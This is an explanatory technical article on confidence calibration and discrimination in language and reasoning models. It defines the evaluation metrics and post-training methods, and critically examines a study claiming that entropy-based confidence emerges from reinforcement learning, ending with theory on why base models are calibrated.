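# Does confidence calibration emerge from post-training in reasoning models?

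## Confidence, calibration and post-training: the basic concepts

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Sometimes nearly all of the probability falls on one candidate. At other times several candidates share it, which looks like uncertainty. Is a model's answer more likely to be right when there is less of this uncertainty over its tokens? If so, is that a result of post-training, meaning all the training that follows the first long round of text prediction?

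The question matters most for reasoning models, which write out their working before the answer (the working and answer together are called a trace). Sharma and Chopra (2025) concluded in *Think Just Enough* that the link between low hesitation and correctness is an emergent property of advanced post-training, meaning that nobody trained for it directly. Other researchers find good calibration before post-training and attribute its later decline to reinforcement learning. The disagreement is partly factual and partly verbal, because two different properties are called calibration.

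### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define the perfect case as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Take a hundred answers that each carry a confidence of 0.8, and about eighty of them should be right.

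Discrimination is how well a confidence signal ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, regardless of the signal's numerical values. The distinction between discrimination and calibration predates language models. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, draw it for medical predictions, where a risk score can match the overall death rate well without separating the patients who will die from those who will survive.

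A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right. Because the right and wrong answers all have the same confidence, it can't be used to decide which ones to check.

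A model with the same 70% accuracy could instead assign 0.6 to every right answer and 0.5 to every wrong one. A reader who accepts only answers above 0.55 would then accept every right answer and reject every wrong one. But the numbers are bad as probabilities, because answers at 0.6 are always right and answers at 0.5 are always wrong.

The second model is much easier to repair. Anyone with a set of marked answers can learn that 0.6 should read as 1 and 0.5 as 0. Guo and colleagues review several methods of this kind, including Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve that maps the model's raw score to the observed rate of correct answers. An increasing curve changes the numbers but not their order. Relabelling can't help the first model in this way because its numbers don't rank its answers. So if some kind of training damages calibration but preserves discrimination, the model's scores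 still contain information about which answers are right, and a modest amount of labelled data will correct the numbers, at least for questions like those in the labelled set.

### The four measures

Write $p_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ for its correctness, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, over $n$ answers.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the usual measure of calibration. Researchers sort the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, usually of equal width, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

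$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The best possible ECE is 0. The model with constant 70% confidence achieves this because all its answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7. The model with confidences of 0.5 and 0.6 has two occupied bins and an ECE of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.43, which is very poor.

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is again better:

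$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - p_i)^2$$

The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, and lower scores are better. The constant model scores 0.21. The perfect ranker has a poor ECE but a slightly better Brier score of about 0.19.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. The curve comes from moving a threshold across all confidence values and plotting, at each position, the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area beneath has a plainer meaning: pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and AUROC is the probability that the correct one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. With $n_1$ correct and $n_0$ incorrect answers,

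$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\Bigr)$$

The constant model has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance, because all its confidences are tied. The model with confidences of 0.5 and 0.6 has a perfect AUROC of 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it works equally well on scores that aren't probabilities.

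Cohen's d also measures discrimination, through averages. It is the difference between two group means in units of their pooled standard deviation. For a signal such as entropy, where a higher value ought to go with a wrong answer,

$$d = \frac{\bar{H}_{\text{wrong}} - \bar{H}_{\text{right}}}{s}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2 + (n_0-1)s_0^2}{n_1+n_0-2}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations among right and wrong answers. Papers do not all subtract in the same order, so a reader has to check what a minus sign means.

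Some papers report d and others AUROC, and a conversion exists. If the signal follows a normal distribution in each group, with the same variance $\sigma^2$, then the difference between one random wrong answer and one random right answer is itself normal, with mean $d\sigma$ and variance $2\sigma^2$. The chance that this difference is positive is

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

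where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A d of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56, a d of 0.5 to 0.64, a d of 0.8 to 0.71 and a d of 2 to 0.92. By Jacob Cohen's own rule of thumb 0.8 is already a large effect, and yet at that size nearly three pairs in ten still come out in the wrong order.

The conversion is only approximate for real data. Austin and Steyerberg tested formulas like this one in simulations and found them accurate up to an AUROC of roughly 0.8 to 0.9, with larger errors for more skewed distributions. Some skew is likely here because entropy cannot fall below zero. A converted figure is therefore less reliable than an AUROC computed directly from the answers.

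### Reading confidence off a model

None of these measures settles where the confidence comes from. Token entropy is the signal closest to the opening question. If the model gives candidate $k$ for the next token the probability $q_k$, the Shannon entropy of that step, in bits, is

$$H = -\sum_k q_k \log_2 q_k$$

Suppose four candidates have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Their base-2 logarithms are −1, −2, −3 and −3, so the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. If the probabilities were 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy would be about 0.24 bits.

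Mean trace entropy is the average of these values over all the tokens in a trace. Nine tokens at 0.24 bits and one at 1.75 give a mean of 0.39, so a long run of routine tokens can easily obscure a single uncertain one. Researchers seldom have probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Sharma and Chopra take the twenty most probable tokens at each step, rescale their probabilities to add up to one, and compute the entropy from those, which limits it to at most $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits.

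Entropy has two limitations as a measure of confidence. First, it reflects uncertainty about wording as well as substance. A model split evenly between "so" and "therefore" has a full bit of entropy but may have no uncertainty about the answer. Second, entropy is not a probability of being correct. Researchers can't compute ECE from an entropy of 0.39 bits until they fit a curve that converts bits into probabilities. A paper that reports only the entropy gap between right and wrong answers has therefore measured discrimination, even if it calls the result calibration.

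Sequence probability uses only the tokens that the model actually produced. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, define it as the product of their probabilities:

$$\text{Conf}(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ the text so far and $\pi_\theta$ the model. Unlike entropy, each factor in the product depends on which token the model writes. In the four-candidate example, the entropy is 1.75 bits whichever token the model writes, while the factor is 0.5 for the most likely token and 0.125 for one of the least likely. The product also shrinks as the text gets longer. A trace of a thousand tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a sequence probability of about 1 in 23,000, so many researchers use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead.

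Semantic confidence avoids the wording problem by grouping responses by meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ask a model the same question many times at temperature 1 (sampling from the model's own probabilities, neither sharpened nor flattened), use a second language model to reduce each response to a short standard answer, and count how often each answer appears. If seven responses in ten reduce to "Canberra", two to "Sydney" and one to "Melbourne", the prediction is Canberra and the semantic confidence is 0.7. This is a proper probability, so ECE applies to it directly. But each question gets only one semantic confidence value, so unlike token entropy and sequence probability, it cannot rank two traces for the same problem.

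Hard problems may produce both more entropy and more errors, so a signal can score well across a whole benchmark simply by tracking difficulty. Testing within-problem discrimination, which is how well the signal ranks several traces for one problem, rules out this explanation because every trace faces the same difficulty.

Verbalised confidence is the confidence level a model outputs when prompted for one, either as a number from 0 to 100 or as a phrase such as "highly likely". Researchers have to convert a phrase to a probability before they can compute the expected calibration error (ECE), and the result may depend on whether they take "highly likely" to mean 0.90 or 0.99.

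Trace length, the number of tokens in the trace, serves as a confidence signal on the assumption that a model writes more when it is unsure. Devic and colleagues connect it with forking tokens, which are words such as "maybe" or "wait" at which the model's next-token entropy is high on average. Identifying these tokens requires access to the model's probabilities, but counting them in a finished trace requires only the text.

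| Signal | What the researcher needs | Responses per question | Usable as a probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean trace entropy | Probabilities of the leading candidates at every token | One | No, it is in bits |
| Sequence probability | Probabilities of the tokens written | One | In form, though it is the probability of an exact wording |
| Semantic confidence | Answer text, and a way to group answers by meaning | Many | Yes |
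| Verbalised confidence | Answer text, and control of the prompt | One | Yes, once phrases have numbers |
| Trace length | The full text of the trace | One | No, it is a count |

The access each method needs, shown in the second column, limits which models outsiders can study. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts methods into black-box, which use only text, grey-box, which also use signals such as token probabilities, and white-box, which need the model's internals. Grey-box methods are becoming unavailable for commercial reasoning models. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), OpenAI withdrew token log-probabilities from its reasoning endpoints, Google disabled them on Gemini 3.x, and Anthropic never offered them. Independent researchers can still examine what these models state and how consistently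 they answer, but cannot compute their token entropy. Claims about entropy therefore rest mostly on models whose weights are public.

In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) respond to the same restriction by training a separate model to predict from the outside whether a response is correct. This may well be useful to whoever deploys the system, but it is weak evidence about the system's own confidence, since the separate model could be recognising difficult questions.

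### From base model to reasoning model

A base model has been through pretraining only. Its objective is maximum likelihood, which comes to the same thing as minimising the cross-entropy loss on a very large body of text:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The loss is small when the model gave high probability to the token that in fact came next.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss, but the text is now example answers, such as replies to instructions or worked solutions. The model still learns to predict the next token of text it didn't write. Developers usually compute the loss only on the answer.

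Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from pairs. For a question $x$ there is a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and training minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to departures from that copy. What counts is the margin between the two answers relative to the old model. The loss can fall even when both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops further.

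Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) drops the example text altogether. The model writes its own traces, an automatic check compares the final answer with the known solution or runs the code against tests, and the reward $R(y)$ is 1 or 0. Ma and colleagues write the objective as expected accuracy,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[R(y)]$$

which is the total probability that the model places on correct traces. A hesitant right answer earns exactly as much as an assured one.

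Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common algorithm for pursuing this objective. It samples a group of $G$ answers to one question and gives each an advantage, its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s_r}$$

with $m$ the mean and $s_r$ the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two answers in a group of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then pushes up the probability of the tokens in the right traces and pushes down that of the tokens in the wrong ones. When all eight are right, or all eight wrong, no answer differs from the mean and the group teaches the model nothing about correctness.

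Distillation trains a student model on the output of a stronger teacher. In the simplest version the teacher writes traces and the student imitates them, which is SFT with a machine as the author. On-policy distillation turns this round: the student writes the trace, and at each token training pulls the student's probabilities towards those the teacher would have given at the same point. A usual objective is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution lies from the teacher's:

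$$L_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}\sum_t \text{KL}\bigl(\pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

In this kind of distillation, the student is trained to match a full distribution at every step, whereas in RLVR it receives a single bit per trace. The distillation loss includes no check of whether the answer is right.

Developers combine these stages in different orders and skip some of them. The 32-billion-parameter models that Devic and colleagues compare all descend from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but their training differs. OpenThinker2 is a supervised fine-tune of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the version already trained to follow instructions. R1-Distill starts from the version without instruction tuning, and Skywork-OR1 adds reinforcement learning to R1-Distill. The meaning of "base" varies as a result. In that paper it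 can refer to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has already had post-training. A comparison of "base" and "reasoning" models may therefore leave out the pretrained model, in which case it cannot show what the first round of post-training did.

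## The study that reported emergence, and what its comparison shows

Sharma and Chopra set out to reduce the computation that reasoning models use. A model can generate thousands of tokens on one hard question, some of them after it has already reached the right answer. If low entropy marks the traces that are already right, a program can measure the entropy and stop the model early. The claim about emergence is a by-product of this project, offered to explain why entropy was informative in three models and apparently not in a fourth.

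### The stopping rule

Sharma and Chopra allowed each model four steps per question, with up to 8,192 tokens per step, and sampled at temperature 0.7. The model answers in the first step and refines that answer in the next three. The stopping rule uses only the mean trace entropy of the first step. If that entropy is at or below a threshold, the program accepts the first answer. Otherwise, the model continues to the refinement steps.

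The main threshold is the mean entropy of the correct answers. On one set of maths problems, correct first-step answers from a Qwen3 model averaged 0.244 bits and incorrect ones 0.447, so the threshold was 0.244. This choice is cautious because it accepts few wrong answers after the first step, though it also sends roughly half of the correct ones through all four steps unnecessarily.

Three alternative thresholds also use the wrong answers. One lies where normal curves fitted to the two groups cross, which is at about 0.346 bits in the Qwen3 example. Another depends on the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers and on the effect size:

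$$\tau = \mu_c + \sigma_c \ln(1 + |d|)$$

It gives almost the same value. The last rule moves part of the way from the correct mean towards the incorrect mean, to about 0.317 bits. These rules need 15 to 25 or more marked examples, compared with 5 to 10 for the simple mean.

The saved computation can go to harder questions. Sharma and Chopra give an example with 100 model calls for 50 questions. If 30 questions fall below the threshold and use one call each, the remaining 20 can have an average of 3.5 calls each.

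The study reports that using the simple mean saves 26.7% to 50.5% with no loss of accuracy. These figures appear to be shares of questions stopped early, not of tokens saved. The reported figure of 36.7% matches 11 of 30 questions, and in one case with that figure, the reported 91% accuracy of the accepted answers matches 10 of 11. A question stopped after the first of four steps still uses the tokens for that step, so if all steps were equally long, stopping 36.7% of the questions there would save about 27.5% of the tokens.

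### Effect sizes in the three models

The three models are GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B, which OpenAI released with public weights, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, from Alibaba. Sharma and Chopra tested them on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 2024 and 2025 and on GPQA Diamond. Each year's AIME papers have 30 problems with whole-number answers, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level, four-option questions in physics, chemistry and biology. They tested the comparison model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, only on GPQA Diamond.

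The table lists their entropies and values of Cohen's d. The counts of right and wrong answers follow from the reported first-step accuracies, except for Llama, where Sharma and Chopra print them. The AUROC column uses the normal-curve conversion, and the intervals use the standard large-sample approximation for the standard error of d,

$$SE(d) \approx \sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0}{n_1 n_0} + \frac{d^2}{2(n_1+n_0)}}$$

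with 1.96 standard errors on each side.

| Model | Benchmark | Right / wrong | Mean entropy in bits, right / wrong | d | Approximate 95% interval | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | AIME 2024 | 21 / 9 | 0.244 / 0.447 | 1.95 | 1.0 to 2.9 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 30B | AIME 2025 | 18 / 12 | 0.260 / 0.449 | 1.82 | 1.0 to 2.7 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 30B | GPQA | 113 / 85 | 0.403 / 0.558 | 0.72 | 0.43 to 1.0 | 0.69 |
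| GPT-OSS 120B | AIME 2024 | 26 / 4 | 0.468 / 0.706 | 1.72 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 0.89 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | AIME 2025 | 23 / 7 | 0.475 / 0.580 | 0.66 | −0.2 to 1.5 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA | 141 / 57 | 0.576 / 0.728 | 0.82 | 0.50 to 1.1 | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | AIME 2024 | 26 / 4 | 0.720 / 0.990 | 1.56 | 0.4 to 2.7 | 0.87 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | AIME 2025 | 24 / 6 | 0.775 / 0.965 | 1.89 | 0.9 to 2.9 | 0.91 |
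| GPT-OSS 20B | GPQA | 123 / 75 | 0.864 / 1.025 | 0.73 | 0.43 to 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPQA | 55 / 143 | 0.242 / 0.255 | 0.19 | −0.12 to 0.50 | 0.55 |

The effects on AIME 2024 are large, but each GPT-OSS model got only about four problems wrong, so the mean and standard deviation for wrong answers come from about four traces per model. The result for GPT-OSS 120B on AIME 2025 is compatible with both no effect and Llama's value of 0.19.

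Two of the AIME effect sizes don't match the means and standard deviations printed beside them. For GPT-OSS 120B on AIME 2025, Sharma and Chopra's own formula, which weights the two variances by group size, gives about 0.81. The printed value of 0.66 matches an unweighted average of the variances. The interval still includes Llama's value. The discrepancy is bigger for GPT-OSS 20B on the same problems, where the printed statistics give a d of about 1.2 to 1.3 instead of 1.89. The 1.89 may be a typo for 1.29. With the corrected d, the AUROC is about 0.81 instead of 0.91.

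GPQA has enough questions to give steadier estimates. The three models have similar effects there, from 0.72 to 0.82, and all the intervals are well above zero.

Sharma and Chopra also ran GPT-OSS 20B on GPQA in a separate experiment on how many candidate tokens the entropy calculation needs. With five candidates d was 0.574, and with twenty it was 0.600, so the number of candidates matters little in that range. But the 0.600 should measure the same thing as the 0.73 in the main results, which used the same model, questions, first step and number of candidates. The mean entropies also differ, at 0.864 and 1.025 bits in the main results and 0.845 and 0.971 bits in the separate experiment. Random sampling could produce a difference of this size, so it is a useful indication of how far one run can be trusted.

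With the simple threshold, the program stops Qwen3 on 100 of the 198 GPQA questions, and Qwen3 gets 92% of those right after all four steps. Its overall accuracy after four steps is 70.7%, which leaves about 49% for the other 98 questions. The split is useful, but it pairs first-step entropy with fourth-step answers, and a program that really stopped early would have to return the first-step answer. In the experiment on candidate tokens, which covers only the first step, GPT-OSS 20B was right on about 80% of the stopped questions and 41% of the rest. In the main results, it was right on 94% of the stopped questions after four steps. The 80% figure is a better guide to how well entropy separates right first-step answers from wrong ones.

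Wrong answers also continued to have higher entropy than right ones when Sharma and Chopra had GPT-OSS 20B refine its GPQA answers over ten steps.

### Discrimination under the name of calibration

Sharma and Chopra measure discrimination, although they call their finding confidence calibration. They report neither an ECE nor a reliability diagram (a plot of accuracy against confidence).

Sharma and Chopra's results show that the same entropy means different things in different models. On AIME 2024, about 0.45 bits is typical of a wrong answer from Qwen3 but of a right answer from GPT-OSS 120B. Even within Qwen3, correct answers on GPQA average 0.403 bits, well above the 0.244-bit threshold for AIME 2024. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge in their limitations that they found no universal threshold and that each pair of model and benchmark needs its own labeled examples.

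The study's evidence can support only the narrower claim that post-training creates discrimination. Another study that finds overconfidence after reinforcement learning does not contradict that claim, because overconfidence is a failure of calibration.

### What the Llama result establishes

Llama's incorrect answers had slightly higher average entropy than its correct ones (0.255 bits versus 0.242), as in the other models. A t-test gave p = 0.230, and Sharma and Chopra concluded that the model lacks the property altogether. They print the effect size d as −0.191, but it should be positive because they define d as the incorrect mean minus the correct mean. A negative value would mean that Llama was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

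A p-value of 0.230 means the data are compatible with no difference, but it doesn't show that there is none. With 55 right and 143 wrong answers, the interval for d runs from about −0.12 to 0.50, so Llama could have no discrimination or a moderate amount. If the true d were 0.3, an experiment of this size would reach significance slightly less than half the time.

The more relevant test compares Llama with the other models. Qwen3's d on GPQA exceeds Llama's by 0.53, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.96. For GPT-OSS 120B the difference is 0.63, with an interval of 0.18 to 1.08. For GPT-OSS 20B it is 0.54, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.97. Using the d of 0.60 from the separate experiment reduces that last difference to 0.41, and the interval then just includes zero. These intervals treat the models' results as independent, although all the models answered the same questions. Entropy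 therefore probably separated right answers from wrong ones less well in the Llama run than in the others. The gap is between AUROCs of about 0.55 and 0.70, which is far smaller than the gap between Llama on GPQA and Qwen3 on AIME.

### Llama's score was close to guessing

Llama answered 55 of 198 questions correctly, or 28%. Random choice among four options would get 49.5 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, so Llama's score is less than one standard deviation above chance. In its model card for *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct*, Meta reports a much higher score on GPQA Diamond, 50.5%, with the model reasoning before it answers and no worked examples in the prompt.

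Near-chance accuracy puts a limit on what any confidence signal can do. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and picks at random on the others. Its accuracy is then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

With 55 right out of 198, $k$ is about 0.037, or seven questions. The other 48 correct answers are lucky guesses. Now give this model a perfect signal, one that separates every known answer from every guess. The seven known answers rank above all the wrong ones, but nothing can separate a lucky guess from an unlucky guess, so those pairs come out at chance:

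$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{7.3}{55} \times 1 + \frac{47.7}{55} \times 0.5 \approx 0.57$$

Llama's converted value was 0.55. The same calculation for Qwen3, at 57% accuracy, gives a ceiling of 0.87. Under this simple model, Llama's low score is enough to explain its weak separation, without considering how it was trained.

Real models don't divide questions neatly into known and unknown. They can rule out two options and hesitate between the others, or consistently choose a tempting wrong answer, and in either case a confidence signal could exceed this ceiling. So the calculation does not prove that Llama's confidence could not have separated right answers from wrong ones any better, but it does show that a near-chance run is a poor test of discrimination.

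Sharma and Chopra do not explain why Llama scored so low. The prompt may have produced too little reasoning, or the grader may have missed correct answers in an unexpected format. Grading errors alone would not explain the weak effect. Suppose Llama answered 100 questions correctly, in line with Meta's figure, and the grader missed 45 of those answers at random. The answers marked wrong would then include 45 right ones and 98 wrong ones, shrinking the measured gap to about 69% of its true size. Correcting for this raises d from 0.19 to only about 0.28. A run in which Llama scored near 50% would be far more informative.

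Llama's entropies were also low in absolute terms. Its wrong answers averaged 0.255 bits, well below the 0.403 bits that Qwen3's correct answers averaged on the same questions. Llama looks overconfident because it combined low entropy with a score of 28%, though entropy alone can't show by how much.

### Did the models differ in reinforcement learning?

Sharma and Chopra call the Llama comparison a controlled experiment. They hypothesise that advanced reinforcement learning creates the separation between right and wrong traces. They describe Llama 3.3 as having standard supervised fine-tuning but not the reinforcement learning found in specialised reasoning models. Their examples of such reinforcement learning are GRPO and PPO (proximal policy optimisation, an older algorithm).

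Meta gives a different account in the model card, which lists both SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward reflects human preferences between answers. The Decoder's *Meta's new Llama 3.3 aims for efficiency with lower computing needs* adds that Meta attributed the model's improvements to a new alignment process and advances in online reinforcement learning. In MediaPost's *Meta Launches New, 'Cost-Efficient' AI Model*, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president of generative AI, credits post-training techniques "including online preference optimization". "Online" usually means that the model trains on answers it has just generated, whereas ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of answer pairs.

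So Llama did have reinforcement learning, or something its developer calls that. It may still have lacked RLVR, since none of these accounts mentions rewards from automatically checked answers. The contrast might then be between rewards for preferred answers and rewards for correct ones. This hypothesis is much more specific than one about advanced post-training in general, and Sharma and Chopra's experiment wasn't designed to test it.

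The Qwen3 model poses the opposite problem. Sharma and Chopra describe it as an instruction-tuned variant with advanced reasoning, which readers could easily take to mean that it thinks at length in a separate block before answering. Qwen states that this version supports only the non-thinking mode and produces no such blocks. It writes its working as part of the answer, as Llama does. Yet it has the largest effect in the study, and on GPQA its d is almost identical to that of GPT-OSS 20B, which ran at high reasoning effort. Entropy can evidently be informative without a separate thinking mode.

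How Qwen post-trained the model is unclear, because the model card lists only pretraining and post-training, without details. The later training seems to have included a lot of reasoning, since accuracy rose from 21.6% for the previous non-thinking version to 61.3% on AIME 2025, and from 54.8% to 70.4% on GPQA. Reinforcement learning, distillation from a stronger model, or both could have produced those gains. The supposed cause of the effect is therefore undocumented in the model where the effect is largest, and the model that was meant to lack that cause had some form of it.

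### What else differs between the models

Even with a full account of each model's training, the comparison would mix several causes. The models come from three companies and have different pretraining data, vocabularies and architectures. Vocabulary can change an entropy average because it determines how text divides into tokens. Llama has 70 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, while Qwen3 has 30.5 billion and uses 3.3 billion at a time. The GPT-OSS models lie on either side of Llama in total size, so the results don't fit a simple pattern of larger models separating better, but the models still aren't equivalent.

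Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, while the Qwen3 version dates from July 2025 and GPT-OSS from August 2025. In those months developers improved many things besides reinforcement learning, including their pretraining data and the synthetic examples they used for fine-tuning. A later model could separate its right answers from its wrong ones because it is better at science questions, whatever kind of training made it better.

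The models also ran under different conditions. Sharma and Chopra ran GPT-OSS on their own hardware with weights compressed to four bits, and used Qwen3 through a hosted service. High reasoning effort also makes GPT-OSS write long traces, so the average covers many more tokens, including any passages of doubt and rechecking. A trace that reaches the 8,192-token limit for a step may contain no answer and count as wrong. Qwen recommends allowing 16,384 tokens for most queries, twice that limit. Qwen3 scored 57% on GPQA after the first step and 70.7% after four, very close to Qwen's own figure of 70.4%.

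Each of these differences could affect entropy, accuracy or the relation between them. A comparison with only one model cannot show how much each difference contributes to the observed gap, and more GPQA questions would only give a more precise measure of their combined effect. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning requires comparing the same model before and after that stage, with everything else held fixed.

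In their abstract, Sharma and Chopra describe the property as absent from standard instruction-tuned and pretrained models, and give Llama 3.3 70B as the example. The Llama model they tested is the Instruct version, which had already been through SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They tested no base model from any family, so they have no data for the claim about pretrained models and cannot show whether entropy already separated right answers from wrong ones when pretraining ended.

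## Why base models can be calibrated before any post-training

Several years before Sharma and Chopra's study, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that Anthropic's larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included example questions with answers. But replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

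Kadavath and colleagues also tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Those models looked miscalibrated, but a temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several evaluations. This adjustment divides all the model's raw scores by one constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 makes extreme probabilities more moderate without changing how the options for each question rank. The success of such a simple adjustment suggests that the training had mostly exaggerated the models' confidence.

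OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 contains calibration plots from before and after post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites the report as evidence that post-training harms calibration. GPT-4 and the 2022 Anthropic models are now several generations old, and these early findings mostly concern questions that a model can answer with a single token.

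### From single tokens to whole answers

For single-token answers, good calibration follows fairly directly from the pretraining loss. Suppose that the next token is "B" in a share $a$ of similar contexts, and the model gives "B" the probability $p$. Ignoring how the model divides the remaining probability, the average cross-entropy loss is

$$-a\log p - (1-a)\log(1-p)$$

The expected loss is lowest when $p = a$, so a model that minimises it gives probabilities that match the frequencies. Statisticians call such a loss proper.

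Calibration is harder to explain for open-ended answers because a model can word the same answer in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" have different probabilities, and it isn't obvious that their total should match the rate at which Paris is the right answer. In November 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues published a theory of why it often does.

They use semantic confidence, the share of sampled responses that give the most common answer. Write $p_\theta(z \mid x)$ for the probability of response $z$ to question $x$, and $B_x(z)$ for the group that $z$ belongs to once a program has sorted responses by meaning. The probability of group $k$ is the sum over all its wordings:

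$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p_\theta(z \mid x)$$

The largest group, $k^*$, is the model's prediction, and its probability $c = \pi_x(k^*)$ is the semantic confidence. With $y$ as the reference answer, the model is semantically calibrated if

$$P\bigl(B_x(y) = k^* \mid c\bigr) = c$$

### Miscalibration as an avoidable loss

Suppose a base model has 70% semantic confidence on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. It could reduce its loss by giving less probability to its most likely answer on each of those questions. This means multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by some factor $e^\tau$, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one. A factor of about 0.64 lowers the confidence from 70% to 60%.

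The reference answer then becomes less probable on the 60% of questions where the favourite was right, and more probable on the other 40%. The net reduction in loss per question is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

Pretraining works by finding reductions in loss like this one, so a well-trained base model should already include the adjustment and have no gap between 70% and 60%.

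Nakkiran and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. Let $\tau$ now be any function that assigns each confidence level an adjustment between −1 and 1. The adjusted model is

$$p_\tau(z \mid x) \propto p_\theta(z \mid x)\,\exp\bigl(\tau(c)\,\mathbf{1}[B_x(z) = k^*]\bigr)$$

Their Theorem 7 states that two conditions are equivalent for any model, any way of grouping responses and any distribution of questions and answers:

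$$P\bigl(B_x(y)=k^* \mid c\bigr) = c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)] \le \mathbb{E}[-\log p_\tau(y \mid x)] \;\text{ for every } \tau$$

A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on its own confidence would lower its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues call this second condition local loss optimality. It is much weaker than having the lowest possible loss. A model that answers most factual questions incorrectly can still satisfy it, as long as its confidence is low on the questions it tends to get wrong.

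The proof looks at what happens when the adjustment is very small. If $\varepsilon$ scales its strength, the slope of the loss at $\varepsilon = 0$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(c)\,\bigl(c - \mathbf{1}[B_x(y)=k^*]\bigr)\bigr]$$

For a calibrated model, the term in the inner brackets averages zero at every confidence level, so the slope is zero for any $\tau$. The loss is convex in $\varepsilon$, so this flat point is a minimum. If the model is overconfident at some level, a negative $\tau$ there gives a downward slope and therefore a lower loss.

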